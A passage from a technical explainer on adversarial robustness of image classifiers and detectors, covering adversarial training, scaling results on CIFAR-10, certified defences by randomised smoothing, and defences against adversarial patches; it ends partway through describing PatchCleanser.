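Training with many PGD steps avoids the sudden collapse but can lead to a slower problem called robust overfitting. If training continues for long enough, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images. The network memorises how to handle attacks on particular training images, which doesn't carry over to new ones. Lin argues that ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting all happen because the network memorises particular training patterns too strongly.

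The usual remedy is early stopping, which means testing the network under attack during training and keeping the weights that did best. Developers should run these tests on images they don't use for the final score, or the score will be slightly too high.

Early stopping also complicates comparisons between methods. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) applied it to standard PGD training, and the resulting network scores 53.42% on RobustBench, just above TRADES. That network is twice as wide as the TRADES one, so the comparison isn't exact, but some of the gain usually credited to TRADES may come from early stopping.

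Weight perturbation also reduces robust overfitting, and so does more data, because the network sees each image fewer times.

### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

RobustBench's records for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 show how much these methods have improved. Two of the milestones come from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). All five networks are WideResNets, and the two numbers after "WRN" give their depth and width.

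| Milestone | Network | Images beyond the original training set | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | None | 44.04% |
| TRADES | WRN-34-10 | None | 53.08% |
| *Unlabeled Data* | WRN-28-10 | Unlabelled photographs | 59.53% |
| *Better Diffusion Models* | WRN-70-16 | 50 million synthetic images | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-94-16 | 300 million synthetic images | 73.71% |

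The architecture and the data were the same for the first gain of nine points, so it came from the training method, including any difference in when training stopped. The next 6.5 points came mainly from data, since the network was slightly shallower than the one used for TRADES.

The rise from 59.53% to 70.69% combines a larger network, far more images and newer training recipes. Other RobustBench entries help to separate these factors. A WRN-70-16 trained without added images scores 57.14%, and one trained on 100 million synthetic images from an earlier generator scores 66.10%. The 2023 network has the same architecture and used half as many synthetic images, but from a better generator, and scores 4.6 points higher. Synthetic data therefore probably accounts for most of the 13.6-point gap between the network trained without added images and the 2023 network, although the recipes also changed.

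Model size contributed less. In two papers, researchers trained a WRN-28-10 (36 million weights) and a WRN-70-16 (266 million) on the same data. The larger network scored 3.1 points higher in one paper and 2.7 points higher in the other.

A comparison by Bartoldson and colleagues helps explain the last three percentage points. They trained a network less than a third the size of the 70.69% network on more images, with the same total computation, and reached 71.59%. So about 0.9 points came from using the computation differently. The other 2.1 came from using more computation to train a larger network, which processed 500 million images, some of them more than once.

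RobustBench still listed this 2024 network as the leader in April 2026. The best entry trained without extra photographs or synthetic images scores 58.09%. About half of the progress since Mądry and colleagues therefore depends on added images and the larger networks that can use them.

### Scaling laws and a ceiling near 90%

To find out how far this can go, Bartoldson and colleagues carried out 238 training runs. They varied the number of weights N from 6 million to 316 million, the number of synthetic images D from 5 million to 100 million, and the quality of the images. One of the formulas they fitted is

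loss = A / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E

where the loss is measured on attacked test images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows, but E remains however large both become. B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

For perfect synthetic images, the fitted value of E is 0.48. The researchers convert loss to accuracy with a straight line fitted to their own networks, so with unlimited weights and images the accuracy would be

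1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.48 ≈ 90%

For PFGM++, one of the best generators they used, E is 0.56, which gives a ceiling of about 84%. The formula predicts an accuracy of about 71% for a network with 316 million weights trained on 100 million PFGM++ images. Doubling both the weights and the images quadruples the computation but raises the predicted accuracy to only about 73%.

These ceilings are extrapolated from networks that reached the low seventies at most, and they apply to one family of networks and one training method. A better architecture or method could change the curve.

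Bartoldson and colleagues then asked whether people could do better than 90%. AutoAttack had made their best network misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these images, and the three people then labelled the clean versions. On average, people did 25% worse on the attacked images. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%.

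The researchers judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because the labelled object was no longer clearly visible. In 39% of these, most participants chose the same wrong class as the network. A change of 8/255 can evidently make the object in a 32 by 32 pixel image hard to recognise, at least when the attack targets a robust network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and the human estimate is 96.46%.

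The close match between the human result and the predicted ceiling may be partly a coincidence. Three colleagues are a very small sample, and the 90.46% figure is based on the assumption that they would make no mistakes on almost three quarters of the images. An attack designed to fool people, rather than the network, might also have fooled them more often. The invalid images are stronger evidence than the match, because anyone can check by eye that the old labels no longer fit.

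Even if 90% is possible, reaching it by scaling alone is impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their best network. That many operations would take 25,000 leading GPUs of the time 3,000 years.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) reached a more pessimistic result in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the best robust accuracy grew with computation raised to the power 0.01. Ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Electricity use rises almost in proportion to computation.

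If that rule held everywhere, going from Debenedetti and colleagues' best result of 60.14% to 73.71% would take several hundred million times as much computation. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% with far less, largely because they had hundreds of millions of synthetic images, while Debenedetti and colleagues used at most one million. The power of 0.01 therefore reflects how little extra computation helps when the data doesn't grow with it.

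Debenedetti and colleagues also found that the choice of loss and weight averaging mattered a good deal without synthetic data, but less than before once it was added, when model size became more important. This agrees with the small gain from weight perturbation on networks that had extra photographs. The team also got only 59.92% using a published recipe that had reported 63.58%, and couldn't find the reason. Differences of two or three points between papers may therefore come from undocumented details.

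*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) studied a different kind of robustness, to visible changes such as coloured masks, blur and unusual artistic styles. It tested 36 existing image models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Attack success rates were about 3 percentage points lower for models with ten times as much training data, and about 13 points lower for models with ten times as many weights. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so these two figures partly measure the same thing. DINOv2, trained on a carefully selected collection, did slightly better than models trained on about 155 times as many images.

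None of these tests used a small ℓ∞ budget, so the percentages are not evidence about RobustBench scores. But the study supports Bartoldson and colleagues' conclusion that image quality matters as well as quantity. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) treats both CIFAR-10 studies as evidence that scale alone will not solve the problem for images.

Much less of this evidence comes from ImageNet, where training takes more compute. Even on CIFAR-10, one long run of the largest network in the study by Debenedetti and colleagues took more than 16 days on four GPUs. Wong and colleagues used single-step training to train an ImageNet classifier in 12 hours, and it had 43% accuracy under PGD at ε = 2/255. That 2020 result was notable for its speed, and others have reached higher accuracy. Its perturbation budget is a quarter of the one used for CIFAR-10, so the two sets of figures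 aren't comparable.

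## What adversarial training costs and leaves uncovered

RobustBench lists each network's clean and robust accuracy, but not how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) estimates that difference for 186 robust models by comparing them with published results for ordinarily trained ones.

### The loss of clean accuracy

All gaps in the table are averages in percentage points. CIFAR-100 has photographs of the same size as CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

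| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model is 99.5% accurate, partly because of a better architecture, so the 12-point gap overstates the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself. The matched comparison is fairer but approximate. For 94 of the 184 matched models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary model with the exact architecture, so he used a related one. He compared the WRN-70-16, for example, with the much smaller WRN-40-8. These substitutions hardly change the CIFAR-10 result, but on CIFAR-100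 only ten models have exact matches, and the gap among those is noticeably smaller. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models had extra training images, which most of their matched baselines probably lacked, so the matched gap may be too small.

The averages include models from as early as 2018. On clean images, the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ budget are 5.9 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model, and the ten most robust ImageNet models are 13.1 points less accurate. Newer robust models are generally more accurate than older ones, but none of the 186 is as accurate as the best ordinary model.

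Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur, as Goodfellow argued. Suppose an attacker alters a share q of the inputs, the ordinary CIFAR-10 model gets all of those wrong, and the robust one gets 53.4% right, the average under AutoAttack. With a loss of 7.6 points on the other inputs, the two models make equally many errors when

7.6 × (1 − q) = 53.4 × q, so q ≈ 12%

If attacks are rarer than that threshold, the ordinary model makes fewer errors in total. The threshold falls to about 1.4% if an error caused by an attacker does ten times as much harm as an accidental one.

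### The argument that the loss is inherent

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple dataset in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each weak feature follows a Gaussian distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is tiny.

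With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each weak feature is almost useless alone, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it has the same sign as y about 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore produces a classifier that relies on the weak features. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, and the average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The same budget moves the strong feature only from 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that uses the strong feature alone is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

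No cleverer combination of features avoids the problem. Consider an input with a strong feature of +1 and a clearly negative average of the weak features. Without an attacker, it almost certainly belongs to class −1, and its strong feature is one of the 5% that are wrong. An accurate classifier must therefore answer −1. But an attacker can make 95% of the examples from class +1 look just like it. In general, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

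(0.95 / 0.05) × δ = 19δ

The limit on robust accuracy is 19% at 99% clean accuracy and 76% at 96%. More training data can't raise it, because it follows from the data distribution. In experiments on real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but reduced it when there were many.

The theorem proves that such distributions exist, but not that photographs follow one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, also states the theorem as an existence result.

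### Replies based on separation, definitions and data

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that classifiers of photographs don't have to trade accuracy for robustness. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between each CIFAR-10 training image and the nearest one with a different label. The smallest distance was 0.212, or about 54 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale, while the usual attack budget is 8 steps. If whole classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class is perfectly accurate and withstands any change smaller than r. This argument doesn't apply to the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, because its classes overlap.

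However, distances between sampled images are weak evidence about whole classes. In the example with 10,000 weak features, two examples from different classes typically differ by more than 5 in at least one feature, over 80 times the attacker's budget. A sample would therefore pass the separation test easily, even though the theorem still holds. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish perfect accuracy and robustness for the whole distribution. Bartoldson and colleagues also found that changes of 8/255 could make people choose the same wrong class as the network, so some CIFAR-10 classes are probably within that distance of each other.

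The experiments by Yang and colleagues are more persuasive. A CIFAR-10 network with standard adversarial training had about 93% accuracy under PGD on its training images but 43.5% on test images, which means that much of its weakness came from poor generalisation. When they added dropout, which switches off random units during training, to TRADES on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, accuracy under PGD rose from 54.4% to 62.4% and clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%. Since both improved, the original training had not reached an inherent limit. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10, where the best clean accuracy among the robust networks was 86.4%, compared with 93.8% for the ordinarily trained network.

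Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, attributed the trade-off between robustness and accuracy to the training objective. Suppose an image has a 90% probability of showing a cat, and a slightly altered version within the budget has an 80% probability. Standard adversarial training uses 90% as the target for both, so it penalises a network that gives the correct probability for each. Their alternative, SCORE, compares the prediction for an altered image with the true probability for that altered image. Nobody knows these probabilities for real photographs, so they minimise an upper bound on the error, replacing the KL divergence with measures such as the squared distance. They report that this improved the results of leading training methods when tested with AutoAttack.

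SCORE identifies a real fault in the usual goal, but it reconciles accuracy and robustness partly by redefining success. In the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier that always gives the true probabilities has a SCORE error of zero, but an attacker with a budget of 0.06 reverses almost all of its answers.

Other researchers look to larger models or more data. According to *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026), Preetum Nakkiran attributed the lost accuracy to models too simple to represent a robust classifier. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that unlabelled data improves the trade-off, but *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) shows that more data can also widen the gap between robust and standard models. On present evidence, better training can recover part of the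 lost accuracy, but nobody has shown that it can recover all of it on photographs.

### Attacks outside the training budget

Adversarial training searches for attacks only within one budget. An attacker who uses another norm, rotates the image or shifts its colours can produce images outside that search. A slightly larger budget can also be enough to change the label. If the linear classifier with 3,072 weights of magnitude 0.01 gives an image a score of 1.0, an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can lower the score by only 0.96, but a change of 9/255 can lower it by 1.08 and flip the label.

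Protecting a classifier against attacks bounded in one norm can also make it more vulnerable to attacks bounded in another. We can compare that classifier with one that uses only 30 inputs, each with a weight of magnitude 0.1. An ℓ1 budget limits the sum of the sizes of all the changes, so an attacker can concentrate the changes on the inputs with the largest weights.

| Classifier | Score shift, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | Score shift, ℓ1 budget of 12 |
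|---|---|---|
| 3,072 weights of 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| 30 weights of 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.20 |

Training against ℓ∞ changes favours the second classifier, which is ten times more exposed to the ℓ1 attack. None of these budgets covers rotations and small spatial distortions well, because shifting an image by even one pixel is a large change in every norm.

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths, to measure how far robustness extends beyond the training attack. The attacks included changes limited by three different norms, colour shifts, two kinds of spatial distortion, changes made through JPEG compression, and changes limited by LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people. The score for each attack is the model's accuracy divided by that of a ResNet-18 trained against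 that attack alone, multiplied by 100, so a model with 30% accuracy scores 50 if the ResNet-18 has 60%.

The best average score was 67.76, but the best worst-case score was only 3.30. Since no specialist can be more than 100% accurate, even the model with the best worst-case score fell to 3.3% accuracy or less under at least one attack, while guessing would give 10%. The models with the best worst-case scores also had low clean accuracy, around 72%.

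Spatial distortions were the hardest to resist. The highest average score against elastic distortions was 38.48, from a model trained only against ℓ∞ changes.

Some methods that raise RobustBench scores did not consistently help in a separate comparison by Dai and colleagues. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally did better across attacks than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Longer training improved the average score but lowered the worst-case score, mainly because of elastic distortions. Adding a million synthetic images raised the average but left the worst case about the same.

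More recent tests have found similar gaps. Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness on leading CIFAR-10 models. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet photographs, half of which were overlaid with semi-transparent geometric masks. The resulting robustness carried over to masks with a different structure but not to masks in new colours. People classified masked photographs with more than 93% accuracy at every opacity tested.

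### Training against several attacks at once

A developer can run several attacks on each training image and minimise either the average or the largest of the resulting losses. *Generalist++* (2025) compares its method with several such methods, including Multi Steepest Descent, which chooses among the norms at each step of the attack. Training with three ten-step attacks per image takes about 21 times as much compute as ordinary training, compared with about 8 times for one such attack.

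In tests by Dai and colleagues, a network trained with extra data against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes had the best average score, 67.76. A network trained only against ℓ2 changes, with a million synthetic images, scored 65.44 and was about three points more accurate on clean images. Without extra data, the three-norm method scored 63.54, so training against three norms helped less than one might expect from the range of attacks it covers.

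The results of these methods are hard to compare because researchers use "union" for different measures. *S2O* (2026) defines union accuracy as the share of images that a network classifies correctly under all three norm attacks, and claims the best published result at two sets of budgets. *Generalist++* uses "union" for the average of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracies. If those accuracies are 30% and 70%, the average is 50%, but the share of images classified correctly under both attacks is at most 30%.

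Defenders can also update a network when new attacks appear. Talluri describes a 2025 method by Dai and colleagues that limits how much the update changes the network's scores, so the network keeps more of its earlier robustness. The method still offers no guarantee against types of attack that the training didn't cover.

### Randomised smoothing and its guarantee

A certified defence gives a lower bound on robust accuracy that no attack within a stated limit can break, whereas AutoAttack gives only an upper bound. Randomised smoothing can certify almost any classifier, and Talluri credits Cohen and colleagues with establishing it for the ℓ2 norm.

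1. Make many copies of the image, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. Classify each copy.
3. Return the most common label, or no answer if the vote is too close.

Let p be the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning label. If p is above one half, no change with an ℓ2 length below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves a share p of a bell curve below it. The formula comes from the worst case, a classifier with a flat decision boundary. If a share p of the noisy copies falls on the correct side, the boundary must be Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the image. The attacker has to move the image all the way to the boundary before half the copies change label. Any other classifier with the same p is at least as hard to fool.

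With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99,

R = 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16

On a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, an attacker who changes all 3,072 values equally reaches this length at

1.16 / √3,072 ≈ 0.021, or about 5.3/255

The largest ℓ∞ change the certificate covers is smaller than the usual budget of 8/255. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius gives a limit below 1/255.

The provider has to estimate p from a limited number of copies. Even if every copy gets the same label, a small sample supports only a modest claim. The table shows the best possible result at 99.9% confidence with σ = 0.5.

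| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Highest p the provider can claim | Certified ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Claiming p = 0.99 requires almost 700 copies, all classified the same way. For a camera that records 30 frames a second, that means over 20,000 classifications a second.

More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also hides the content of the image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a radius of at least the stated size. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) gives these approximate values for basic randomised smoothing on the handwritten digits of MNIST:

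| σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 96.6% | 85.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 97.4% | 90.2% | 70.6% | 23.8% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 77.0% | 62.4% | 42.8% | 18.6% | 5.6% |

Certified accuracy depends heavily on the training method. At σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.75, it was 69.0% with basic smoothing and 96.0% with Consistency, a training method designed for smoothed classifiers. Digits are an easy case because they remain legible under noise that would obscure a detailed photograph.

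For photographs, researchers now often place a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier to remove the added noise. This resembles diffusion purification, which collapsed under adaptive attacks, but the certificate depends on the distribution of the votes, not on hiding a gradient. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tested such systems on ImageNet with a classifier that is 88.6% accurate on clean images. Extra denoising steps added randomness and lowered clean accuracy. Taking five votes instead of one raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy further, so even among certified systems, improving the guarantee can reduce accuracy on clean images.

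Another kind of certificate avoids repeated classification by using a network whose scores can change only at a limited rate. If no score can change by more than the ℓ2 length of the change to the image, and the top score leads by 1, no change shorter than 0.5 can alter the label. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) uses networks with this limit, called 1-Lipschitz networks, and describes certified accuracy as a conservative substitute for true robust accuracy. The network may withstand much larger changes than the proof covers.

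### What a certificate does not promise

A certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same, so a smoothed classifier that confidently mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign can certify the wrong label. The guarantee from smoothing is also statistical. At 99.9% confidence, the provider accepts up to a 0.1% chance of overstating the radius for any one image. The guarantee applies only if the deployed system adds the noise and counts the votes, so a company that uses the underlying classifier alone to save time has no certificate.

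The proof also depends on the software computing it correctly. Talluri cites work that found bugs in three established verifiers, which are programs that try to prove a network's robustness by analysing its calculations.

In a car or a surveillance system, a certificate for a classifier doesn't cover the detector that finds the object, the tracker that follows it or the software that acts on the result. The certificate also covers only the stated kind of change to the pixels. Turning one black pixel white has an ℓ2 length of 1.7, which is more than the radius of 1.16 in the worked example. An 8-by-8 patch that moves every colour value by 0.5 has a length of 6.9, so certifying a system against patches requires a different method.

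## Defences against adversarial patches

Adversarial training against small-norm changes doesn't cover patches, which can change the pixels in their region by any amount. The defender also doesn't know where that region will be. A 32-by-32-pixel patch covers only 2% of a 224-by-224 image, but it fits in 193 × 193 = 37,249 positions, far too many to attack separately at every training step. People can see such a patch, but many remote cameras run with little human supervision, as *From Vulnerability to Robustness* (2025), a survey of patch attacks, points out.

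Training on faint changes can make a detector more or less resistant to patches. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, attacked detectors with the person-hiding patch of Thys and colleagues. Training on small ℓ∞ changes raised the average precision (AP) of Faster R-CNN under this attack from 37.3% to 56.1%, but it lowered the AP of FCOS, a detector that predicts boxes in a single stage, from 53.9% to 29.9%. Defences designed for patches find and remove the patch, train the model on patches, or prove that no patch up to a certain size can change the answer.

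### Finding a patch by its entropy

Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, look for regions whose pixel values are hard to predict. They measure this with Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵥ log₂ pᵥ

where pᵥ is the share of pixels in a small window that have the value v. A uniformly grey window has an entropy of 0 bits, and one in which all 256 values are equally common has 8 bits. Patches had a mean entropy at least 30% or so higher than that of natural images. An optimised patch has to pack a lot of information into a small area, and its entropy rises towards that of random noise as the optimisation proceeds.

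Jedi processes each image as follows.

1. Slide a window across the image and record the entropy at each position.
2. Keep the positions where entropy exceeds μ + wσ. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for clean images, and w depends on the current image and on how many false alarms the owner will accept.
3. Discard small scattered spots, which mostly come from the edges of real objects.
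4. Expand the remaining spots into a complete patch shape with an autoencoder, a small network trained on masks of likely patches.
5. Fill the shape with colours from the surrounding pixels, and run the model on the result.

If clean windows average 4 bits of entropy with a standard deviation of 1, and w is 1.5, Jedi marks every window above 5.5 bits. A fixed threshold would work badly because a forest naturally has much higher entropy than a clear sky.

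Tarchoun and colleagues counted a patch as found if the mask and the patch had an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. Jedi found 87% to 93% of ordinary patches in three tests, while LGS, an older defence that smooths areas with abrupt changes between pixels, found 34% to 57%. With natural-looking patches from a generative network, Jedi found only 38.8%, while LGS found 73.1%. Jedi still restored up to 76% of the detections that these patches had suppressed, perhaps because painting over part of a pattern can be enough to stop it working.

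### Segmenting the patch

Segmentation-based defences decide pixel by pixel what belongs to the patch. SAC trains a network to do this on images of known attacks. *PAD* (2024) needs no such training and relies on the patch being unrelated to its surroundings. It makes one heat map of regions whose content is unrelated to the rest of the scene and another of regions whose image properties differ from it. It then combines the maps, uses the general-purpose segmentation model SAM to find exact outlines, and blackens the outlined regions. NutNet uses an autoencoder that reproduces clean image regions well but unfamiliar ones badly, and turns the badly reproduced regions grey.

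Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared nine defences that have no proof of robustness. They tested the defences on 94 patches, made with 13 attack methods and optimised against 11 detectors. In the main test, the patches were optimised without taking the defences into account. The table gives average precision (AP) for detecting people, averaged over all attacks and detectors, and the lowest AP for any single combination of attack and detector.

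| Defence | Mean AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | – |
| NutNet | 76.5% | 55.8% |
| PAD | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NAPGuard | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| LGS | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| SAC | 60.9% | 20.6% |
| Jedi | 58.9% | 19.0% |

NutNet took about 0.07 seconds per image, SAC 0.04, Jedi 3.4 and PAD roughly 30. A camera recording 30 frames a second leaves 0.033 seconds per frame, so even SAC, the fastest, would have to skip frames on the hardware used. NutNet's average also includes a failure on YOLOv7, where it lowered AP from 65.1% to 63.7%.

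A defence that locates patches more accurately does not necessarily stop more attacks. NAPGuard, a detector trained to recognise patches, produced the most accurate masks, but fewer attacks succeeded against NutNet. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend judging a defence by how well the model detects the attacked objects with the defence in place.

Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *Saliuitl*, criticise these methods for altering every image, including the great majority that nobody has attacked. Their own method applies many thresholds to the activations of an early layer, and a small network uses how the active areas shrink to detect whether a patch is present. The method fills in suspicious areas only if the network detects a patch. In object detection, it recovered up to 42.63 percentage points more of the attacked images than recent defences that lost as many correct predictions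 on clean images.

### Natural-looking patches and attackers who know the defence

A defence that learns from examples can miss patches that look different from those examples. Zheng and colleagues tested two kinds of natural-looking patch, GNAP and DM-NAP, alongside the garish patch of Thys and colleagues. The figures are average precision (AP) for detecting people.

| Patch | No defence | SAC | PAD | NutNet |
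|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | 33.9% | 52.4% | 68.4% | 72.3% |
| GNAP | 73.5% | 73.5% | 83.2% | 80.5% |
| DM-NAP | 71.2% | 71.4% | 84.6% | 81.3% |

SAC had no useful effect on either natural-looking patch, GNAP or DM-NAP, and its masks barely overlapped GNAP (0.07%). But these patches were much weaker than the ordinary one even without a defence, so there was less damage to repair. With PAD or NutNet, the detectors found more people behind the natural-looking patches than behind the ordinary one, so an attacker facing either defence gains nothing by choosing a natural-looking patch.

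Earlier work assumed that defences miss natural-looking patches because these have less fine detail than other patches. Zheng and colleagues measured the detail and found little difference. They think defences miss natural-looking patches because these differ from one another and from the patches that defences are usually trained on. Their retraining results support this. With the defence SAC, the detector's average precision (AP) against a patch called AdvCloak was only 4.2%, but it rose to 71.3% after they retrained SAC on a wide range of patches that did not include AdvCloak. With Ad-YOLO, which adds "patch" as a class that the detector can recognise, AP rose only from 18.3% to 22.4%.

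Adaptive attacks are a harder test, but *PatchZero* (2023), which describes a defence that blanks out detected patches, reported that very few patch defences consider them. When Li and colleagues optimised patches against Faster R-CNN and each defence together, AP was 38.5% with PatchZero, hardly better than the 37.3% without a defence. With LGS it was 24.1%, which is worse than no defence. An attacker can get past LGS by adding a smoothness term to the loss, as patch designers already do for printing.

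Jedi held up better, with 64.4%. Tarchoun and colleagues had tried an attack that limits the patch's entropy, and found that it escaped detection but lost much of its effect on the model. An attacker therefore has to weaken a patch to hide it from Jedi, but can smooth it to hide it from LGS with little loss of effect.

In the adaptive tests by Zheng and colleagues, PAD also remained relatively robust, while SAC was easy to bypass. They attribute PAD's robustness to the difficulty of optimising through the large SAM model. They attribute the resistance of DIFFender, a defence built on a diffusion model, to its randomness. Neither explanation is reassuring, because both defences may only be masking the gradient, as diffusion purification did.

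Adversarial clothing defeats patch removal because blanking out the pattern would also remove most of the visible person. AdvTexture repeats a pattern over an entire outfit, and AdvCaT makes the pattern look like camouflage. Li and colleagues tested ten defences that don't use adversarial training, and none kept AP above 6% against either texture.

### Training on patches and faint changes together

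PBCAT, the method that Li and colleagues propose, adapts adversarial training to detectors. For each training image, it works roughly as follows.

1. Choose a random position near the middle of each object's box for a square patch, whose side is 28% of the box's diagonal. Leave about half the objects without a patch.
2. Divide each patch into 8 by 8 cells, and compute the gradient of the detector's loss.
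3. Keep the 32 cells with the largest average gradients, and drop the rest.
4. Change the pixels in those cells by up to 64 steps out of 255, and every pixel in the image by up to 4.
5. Train the detector on the result.

For a person in a box of 60 by 80 pixels, the patch is about 28 pixels wide and covers 17% of the box, or 8% after half the patch's cells are removed. The patch's position has to vary, or the detector could learn to infer the box from the patch. PBCAT saves time by obtaining the gradients for the pixels and the weights from the same calculation, and by carrying the pixel changes over from one step to the next. Training Faster R-CNN this way took 44 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 34 hours for training on faint changes alone.

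All the attacks in the table are adaptive, and the figures are AP for people. The researchers tested the patches on photographs, and the two textures on computer-generated people in real scenes.

| Faster R-CNN with | Clean photographs | Patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| SAC | 96.2% | 57.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Jedi | 92.3% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
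| Training on faint changes | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

PBCAT performs best of these against every attack, but it lowers the score on clean photographs by 0.8 points. On the clean computer-generated scenes, its AP was 92.5%, compared with 86.4% for the undefended detector. Both clean tests cover only people, one of the 80 kinds of object the detector learned, so they give little evidence of how PBCAT affects detection of the others.

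The defence depends more on combining patches with the faint changes than on the patches themselves. Training on patches alone left an AP of 35.4% under the patch attack, slightly below the undefended detector. Adding the faint changes raised it to 72.8%, and choosing cells by gradient raised it to 77.6%. Against AdvTexture, the same three versions scored 1.6%, 24.9% and 63.3% (the paper also gives 60.2% for the last). Making the training patches much larger to imitate clothing weakened the defence. Li and colleagues suspect that a large unrestricted patch destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn from it.

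The gains vary between detectors and attacks. PBCAT raised FCOS's AP from 53.9% to only 58.0% under the patch attack, but from 0% to 55.1% under AdvTexture. DN-DETR, a transformer, reached 56.8% with PBCAT under AdvCaT but only 16.8% under AdvTexture. Many published patches target YOLO detectors, but Li and colleagues did not train any because their method starts from an adversarially trained image network and none was available for YOLO.

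One check suggests that these gains are real. Patches made against a PBCAT detector did more damage to it than patches made against another PBCAT detector. FCOS, for example, had an AP of 58.0% under its own patches and about 80% under those from the other two detectors. If the defence were only masking gradients, the transferred patches would tend to do more damage than the direct ones.

### Two rounds of masking

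PBCAT's results apply only to the attacks it has been tested against. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents a provable defence that works with any image classifier. The defender assumes a single patch no larger than a known size and prepares a set of masks, at least one of which will completely cover the patch wherever it is.

For a patch p pixels wide and masks placed s pixels apart, each mask must be at least

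m = p + s − 1

pixels wide. Any patch that sticks out beyond one mask then fits under the next. With six positions in each direction on a 224-pixel image and a patch 32 pixels wide, s is 33 and m is 64. The defender therefore needs 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels, each covering about 8% of the image. The defence then runs in two rounds.

1. Classify the image 36 times, once under each mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
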